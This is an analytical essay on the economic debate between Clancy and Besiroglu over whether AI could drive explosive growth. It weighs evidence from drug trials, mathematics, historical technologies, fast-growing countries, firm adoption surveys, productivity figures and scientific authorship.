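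The same rule shows how frictions that matter little individually can add up to a tight limit. Suppose that five frictions each prevent a different 3% of the work from speeding up, while everything else becomes instant. With only one of them, the work could go 33 times as fast. With all five, 15% of the original time remains, so the work can go at most 6.7 times as fast. Tenfold growth would require the share of work that can't speed up to be below 10%.

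Clancy calls many of Besiroglu's replies "pretty speculative" and turns them into five open questions. He asks whether AI can learn a lot from parallel experiments, whether it can design much better ones, and whether it can skip some by simulating them. He also asks whether the gains will be large enough to force regulatory reform, or whether AI will weaken labour so much that AI's owners get their way. Clancy accepts that one combination of answers leads to explosive growth but suspects that most don't.

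The odds of explosive growth depend on how many of the five replies to Clancy have to be right. Parallel trials, better experimental design and simulation are ways around slow experiments, while reform and the weakening of labour are ways around regulation. Suppose each reply independently has a 50% chance of being right. If explosive growth needs all five, the odds are 3%. If it needs only one way around each obstacle, the odds are 66%. Neither number is a forecast, since both leave out the other frictions. But Clancy has to show that the replies can't substitute for one another, as well as that each is doubtful.

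In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Luisa Rodriguez raised Davidson's objection that people would aim enormous numbers of AI workers at these bottlenecks. Clancy said he was unsure, but he runs a grant programme on problems he considers important and has found it hard to persuade everyone to fix them. He also said that some problems remain unsolved because they are hard, even though people have long had strong incentives to solve them.

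Investment in medicine supports Clancy's case, because investors often avoid a bottleneck instead of trying to remove it. Teslo cites a 2015 study of research spending on cancer. The FDA nearly always accepts early signs of success, such as a laboratory measurement, in trials for blood cancers, but only about half the time for solid tumours. Accepting them makes trials shorter. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. Investors had a strong incentive to make solid-tumour trials faster, but many put their money elsewhere.

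The EIG essay supports Clancy's conclusion in a different way. It describes research by Teresa Fort and colleagues using four decades of data on American firms. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and still turn those ideas into growth, but that something else is slowing all firms down. If so, many more ideas from AI might not produce a boom, just as Clancy says. But the research also contradicts his model's assumption that ideas get harder to find.

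### Mathematics and drug development

If frictions matter as much as Clancy thinks, AI should advance much faster in fields that have few of them. Mathematics has almost none. Nobody has to recruit patients or apply for a permit, and a program can check a finished proof line by line, which gives an AI feedback as quick and reliable as it gets from a game of chess.

AI settled several famous mathematical problems in 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, but the 88 hours may leave out some human effort. Even so, the case illustrates Besiroglu's thousandfold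 increase in thinking, applied to a problem that requires little else.

Drug development has almost every friction on Clancy's list. AI has sped up its early stages. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, says it takes 12 to 18 months to choose a molecule for further development, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years. Trials in people have not become faster. The median drug spent ten years in clinical development in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs and analyses trials. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, notes that this matches the longest median of the past decade. If choosing a molecule takes four years and the trials take ten, making the choice instant would cut the total time by less than a third.

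Nature causes only part of that delay. Insilico's drug rentosertib treats a disease that scars the lungs, and AI identified its target in the body and designed the molecule. The drug entered Phase I, the first stage of human testing, in 2021 (*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*). Phase III, the large final stage, began only in July 2026 and will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. Patients in the Phase IIa trial took the drug for just 12 weeks, so much of the five years must have gone on recruitment, analysis, funding and approvals. Better organisation could shorten all of these, as Besiroglu would expect. But across the industry, the gaps between trials grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

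AI-designed drugs seem to pass the first stage of trials more often. Roland reports that at small companies 75% of drug programmes that used AI succeeded in Phase I, well above comparable programmes without it. The two groups did equally well in Phase II, and too few have reached the end of Phase III to compare. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that this is because AI has improved the molecules but not yet people's understanding of disease. Phase I mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, while Phase II tests whether hitting the chosen target helps patients. The samples are small, though, and *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports a suspicion that the Phase I advantage comes partly from choosing well-understood, safer biology.

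By October 2026 the FDA had fully approved no drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (pharmaphorum, 2026) reports that the FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027. It is doubtful that zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because its developers relied heavily on physics-based simulation, in work that IntuitionLabs dates to about 2016. By September 2025 investors had put more than $18 billion into over 200 companies that promised to develop drugs faster with AI, but Fortune (2025) found their confidence starting to waver.

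Long trials can delay new medicines without reducing how many arrive each year, so these limits support Clancy's case less than they seem to. About 90% of the drugs that enter trials fail. If AI designed drugs that always worked, and each trial still took ten years, the same number of trials would produce medicines at ten times the present rate after a ten-year wait.

Teslo gives two reasons to doubt that this will happen soon. First, AI would need far more data from human bodies to design such drugs. That data comes from trials, which are slow, so trials also limit how fast AI can improve. Second, a high success rate doesn't guarantee that companies will run the trials. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs on a type of rat that predicts human results so well that 84% of Phase III trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.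 Fractures are rare, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Companies could measure bone density instead, but qualifying it as a substitute took 12 years.

The contrast between the two fields supports Clancy's point that AI can become vastly better at thinking without greatly speeding up a field that depends on human trials, at least for several years. It supports Besiroglu on another point, because AI took over difficult intellectual work in mathematics far more abruptly than in Clancy's model, which assumes steady automation.

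This evidence doesn't show which of them is right about the whole economy. Most industries need more real-world testing than a proof does but less than a drug does, and few have to wait ten years to find out whether a product works. The drug evidence also comes from older AI. Researchers designed rentosertib before 2021 with AI far weaker than the systems that solved Navier–Stokes, and at the present speed of trials, drugs designed by those newer systems won't reach patients until the mid-2030s.

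## What earlier technologies and fast-growing countries show

When Clancy turns from single industries to the whole economy, he argues mainly from history. He thinks several past episodes resembled an AI boom, and that growth stayed well below 20% a year in each.

### Electricity, chemistry and computing

Clancy and Besiroglu agree that American growth stayed near 2% a year for more than a century, even as electricity, industrial chemistry and computers transformed daily life. Machines took over unloading ships, assembling goods and doing calculations, and the people who had done this work moved to other jobs, but growth did not speed up. Clancy sees no reason why automating cognitive work should be so different.

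Electricity and computers may have kept growth from falling below 2%, since growth would have slowed without them if ideas get harder to find. Clancy's model implies this, because in it growth stays steady only if automation continues. The century's record therefore fits his model well, but it can't show what would happen if automation suddenly sped up a lot.

Besiroglu replies that none of the earlier technologies could replace human labour in general. A dynamo can't do research, so building more dynamos doesn't add researchers the way a growing population does. Clancy accepts that machines able to do everything would be different. His argument from history applies to the long period before such machines exist, when machines can do only some of the work.

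Other writers' work on economic history also supports Clancy's case. Bianchini and Coroama's *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) summarises a 1990 paper by Paul David on how factories adopted electricity. Most owners kept their existing arrangements at first, and productivity rose by the full amount only after they redesigned their factories around electric power. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* describes a related pattern called the productivity J-curve. Measured productivity often falls when firms adopt a major technology, because they spend money on reorganising and training that the statistics don't count as output. One estimate that corrects for this in computing puts productivity 15.9% above the official level. Even if that whole gain had come in one decade, it would have added only about 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

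Besiroglu expects AI to require less reorganising than past inventions, which each automated a small part of production and required many expensive changes at the same time. An AI that can do everything a person can do could take over many tasks at once, and an office built for people would suit it. If a machine could do only 60% of a job, the company would still have to rearrange the rest, as factory owners had to.

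### Moore's law

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Clancy drew a second argument from computing. One route to explosive growth is to do vastly more of the tasks machines already do well, and he says the world has "kind of" run that experiment. The regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, known as Moore's law, multiplied the work done on computable tasks by something like a million or a billion, but economic growth did not noticeably rise. Clancy concludes that doing more of those tasks does little to make up for the work that only people can do.

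How much this proves depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. Suppose that computers do 10% of the economy's tasks and become a million times more productive over fifty years. If σ is 1, output would rise about fourfold, adding 2.8 percentage points a year to growth, which would be impossible to miss. If σ is 0.5, output would rise by at most 23%, or 0.4% a year. At 0.61, the default in Epoch's GATE model, it would rise by at most 31%, or 0.5% a year, and with σ near 0, by at most 11%.

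So Clancy has good grounds for thinking σ is below 1, but economists would struggle to pick out any of the smaller effects in the growth figures. They therefore can't use Moore's law to determine whether σ is 0.6 or close to 0, and the cap on gains from partial automation depends heavily on that value. Besiroglu also expects most of the growth to come from machines taking over new tasks, and faster chips alone were not a test of that.

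The debate included a similar exchange about AI itself. Besiroglu said that the computation used to train AI systems had grown about 100-million-fold in a decade (though he also said that it doubled every six months, which would give only a millionfold increase). Clancy answered that economic growth had not sped up. In the spring of 2023, however, hardly any businesses were using these systems.

Programming now gives Clancy a better example. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, cites research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang on the stages of software production. AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of releases.

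### Countries fifty years behind

Clancy begins his third argument by imagining that 100 billion digital scientists have handed over blueprints for all the technology that people would otherwise invent in the next fifty years. He told 80,000 Hours that many countries are already in that position, because the technology in wide use there is fifty years behind America's. They even have some advantages, since they can buy chips from existing factories, skip landlines for mobile phones, and borrow from abroad to pay for it.

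Fast-growing countries don't make fifty years of progress in a single year. The best performers, in East Asia, grew at about 10% a year, with perhaps 15% in an exceptional year. The few countries that have reached 20% were nearly always small ones that had discovered natural resources.

Fifty years of growth at 2% raises income about 2.7-fold, and a country growing at 10% achieves the same increase in a little over ten years. The most successful countries grew at about that faster rate, which is roughly half of what explosive growth would require. But Besiroglu cites the same East Asian booms as evidence against dismissing very fast growth in advance.

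Whether the comparison is fair depends partly on institutions. Countries that have fallen fifty years behind often have worse governments than the United States, as Benjamin Jones pointed out to Davidson, so America might make better use of the blueprints. Clancy tries to allow for this by looking only at the top 1%, the countries that changed their governments and "got the right people in charge". That deals with much of the problem. A frontier country would also have to build the new factories from scratch, a difficulty that followers avoid.

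A bigger weakness of the comparison is that a country catching up gains existing technology but no extra workers, so its own people still have to learn and run the new industries. An economy with advanced AI would also gain digital workers that could both design and manage factories. Clancy said in the debate with Besiroglu that a sudden influx of intelligence did not drive the Asian booms. He meant that the booms were poor precedents for explosive growth from AI, but for the same reason they can't show that 10% growth is the limit.

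Clancy also draws a parallel with the early growth models of Robert Solow and others. In these models, an extra machine adds most to output where machines are scarce, so investment should pour into poor countries and help them catch up. Clancy imagines objecting at the time that many frictions would get in the way, and being told that the differences in capital were so enormous that they would overwhelm "any little frictions". The frictions turned out to matter more. People now make a similar argument that the enormous number of AI workers will overwhelm the obstacles to growth. The earlier failure doesn't prove this prediction wrong, but it is a good reason to ask *how* all that extra labour would remove a particular obstacle.

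### Growth before the Industrial Revolution

People who expect explosive growth often point out that growth has jumped tenfold before. By Clancy's figures, it averaged perhaps 0.1% a year in the centuries before the Industrial Revolution and between 1% and 1.6% afterwards. Clancy used the economist Angus Maddison's long-run estimates to check how unusual the new rates were. He told 80,000 Hours that growth reached industrial-era rates about a third of the time between about 1200 and 1600. It even averaged those rates over some periods of around thirty years, but later declines wiped out the gains.

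On this account, earlier economies had also grown but then lost the gains in slumps, so industrial growth was new mainly because it lasted. Countries today don't regularly grow by 20% and then lose the gains, so Clancy thinks a jump to 20% growth would be less precedented than the Industrial Revolution was.

Medieval incomes rose and fell with the harvest, so growth could have exceeded 1.6% a third of the time by chance. If growth averaged 0.1% with a standard deviation of four percentage points, for example, it would exceed 1.6% in about 35% of years. The thirty-year runs are better evidence, because good and bad harvests mostly cancel out over that long, but some may have been recoveries from war or plague. Estimates of medieval output are also rough.

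Besiroglu looks at a much longer period, starting before the invention of farming. His feedback loop between population and ideas fits the economist Michael Kremer's reading of history, in which population and output accelerated together. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Medieval booms and slumps don't contradict this pattern, which describes averages over many centuries.

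Besiroglu concedes that the historical data can be unreliable. The way the feedback loop ended should also worry him. It worked for thousands of years until richer families stopped having more children, a change that someone extrapolating from the earlier trend would not have predicted. Clancy expects something equally ordinary to get in the way of AI, but he grants that past accelerations are a good reason to give explosive growth some chance.

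When Luisa Rodriguez asked Clancy in the 80,000 Hours interview what had changed his thinking, he said, among other things, that the Maddison data had made him more confident and progress in language models had made him less so, although he wasn't sure that this progress had much to do with explosive growth. He was thinking of his former full-time job, writing reviews of research. He said AI was "not there yet", but he expected it to take over that work before long. The loss of one occupation would still be consistent with his model.

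### Business adoption in 2026

Rodriguez also asked what early signs would suggest that explosive growth was more plausible than Clancy thought. Clancy's first sign was rapid adoption of AI across many industries, which would count against his theory because it rests on frictions. The second was shrinking scientific teams. The number of authors per paper has risen for decades as research has become harder, and it might fall if scientists gave their coauthors' work to AI. He thought adoption was probably the better indicator.

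The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The share that said they had recently used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. The bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, which gave a much higher figure. That share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. It was 25.0% at the start of November, but by then the survey was asking about "Super Intelligence" because of a White House order, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

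Firms have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% said they planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that the actual rate matched this by the end of June. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. The November rate was 25%, slightly above that range, so adoption has at least kept up with firms' plans.

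AI use remains uneven across industries and firm sizes. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate of AI use in early May at 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. The rates in information and finance had not changed significantly since December. Manufacturing and wholesale also lag, according to the National Academies. Health care is slightly ahead of the national average, but nursing and residential care homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Larger firms use AI more, so *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the 18% of firms using it around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment.

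These surveys count any use at all, so a shop that asks a chatbot to draft one advertisement counts as an adopter. Clancy's model depends on how much work machines take over, and the evidence suggests that this is still small. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three. Tabarrok notes that in the American survey, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed how many people they employed.

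Adoption could speed up if AI managed it. Better agents could study how a company works, redesign its procedures and train its staff, so firms would no longer need scarce specialists for this work. This is a serious objection to Clancy, because he mostly reasons from technologies that could not help people adopt them. Besiroglu also expects AI to fit into existing processes, which would speed adoption too.

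But someone first has to decide to use the AI, and most firms that don't use it think it doesn't apply to their operations, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. Even mathematicians seem slow to use it for easy jobs. Brand had AI agents check 4,800 proofs from papers posted online. If authors were already checking their work with AI, Brand expected recent papers to have fewer errors. The error rate was, if anything, higher in 2025, and some of the extra mistakes were simple algebra slips. Checking a proof this way requires no permit or new equipment. However, the authors had weaker models than Brand used, so part of the explanation may be that AI was less helpful at the time.

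### Productivity growth

American output per hour grew 2.8% over the latest year, compared with 2.2% a year over six years, according to calculations by the economist Jason Furman that Imas cites in a review of evidence up to March 2026. The six-year figure is the best for any business cycle since 1973 except the dotcom boom, but only about average for the whole postwar period. Furman used to doubt that AI was affecting the national figures, but he now agrees with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that it may be, as does Imas.

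Even if AI accounts for the entire difference between 2.2% and 2.8%, it has added only 0.6 percentage points to growth, while explosive growth would require adding about 18. But Besiroglu's forecast concerns AI that can do most or all human work, so it doesn't imply a boom yet. Furman's data also end in 2025, too early to reflect the newest AI agents.

Studies of individual workers often find larger gains. For example, customer-support staff at one software company resolved about 15% more problems per hour with an AI assistant. Imas suggests that bottlenecks explain much of the gap, since a programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review it. Clancy's argument about essential tasks implies the same kind of gap.

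### The size of scientific teams

Clancy's second sign has partly appeared. Bianchini and Coroama studied 117,211 papers in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that covers most sciences and lists what each author did. The average number of authors fell from 6.62 in 2018–2019 to 6.23 in 2024–2025. Within teams, fewer people shared each kind of work. For example, the proportion of authors credited with writing was 2.7 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2022, or about a quarter of a person in a team of ten. Teams whose members had all published together before barely changed how they divided the work, so they seem to have kept their old arrangements, as David's factory owners did.

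Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, tracked authorship in a database of more than 300 million works. The share of papers with a single author had been falling for decades, but around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 the decline slowed, stopped or reversed in 23 of 26 fields. The average number of authors also stopped growing or began to fall in most fields. Computer science and psychology were among the fields where solo work recovered most, while chemistry and physics hardly changed. We would expect this pattern if AI can replace a coauthor who writes code but not one who runs laboratory equipment.

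Some of the lost coauthors may have been included mainly to help with the English. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) found that *PLOS ONE* teams shrank between 2022 and 2025 only when the first author was not a native English speaker. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found smaller teams on papers whose text looked more AI-written, though the evidence was weaker in *Nature* journals. Using AI instead of a coauthor to polish prose saves time but removes few of the bottlenecks Clancy has in mind.

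AI may also make large collaborations easier to run. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) finds that social and behavioural scientists who write with AI work with more coauthors, and that since 2024 they have also published more papers alone. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) traced the careers of 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. By 2025 their collaborators came from an average of 5.2 fields, compared with 4.4 if the earlier trend had continued.

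None of these studies can prove that AI caused the changes. ChatGPT became available to nearly everyone at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare against, and the end of the pandemic also changed how scientists worked together. Matsui adds that some of the new solo papers may come from paper mills, businesses that mass-produce low-quality research.

If AI were doing the work of coauthors, each remaining author should be producing more. Brand checked for this on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, and found that teams are still growing. Researchers who were already posting before 2020 now put their names on more papers each year, but when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, their output was roughly flat. The number of papers about AI more than quadrupled in recent years, while growth in most other fields accelerated little or not at all.
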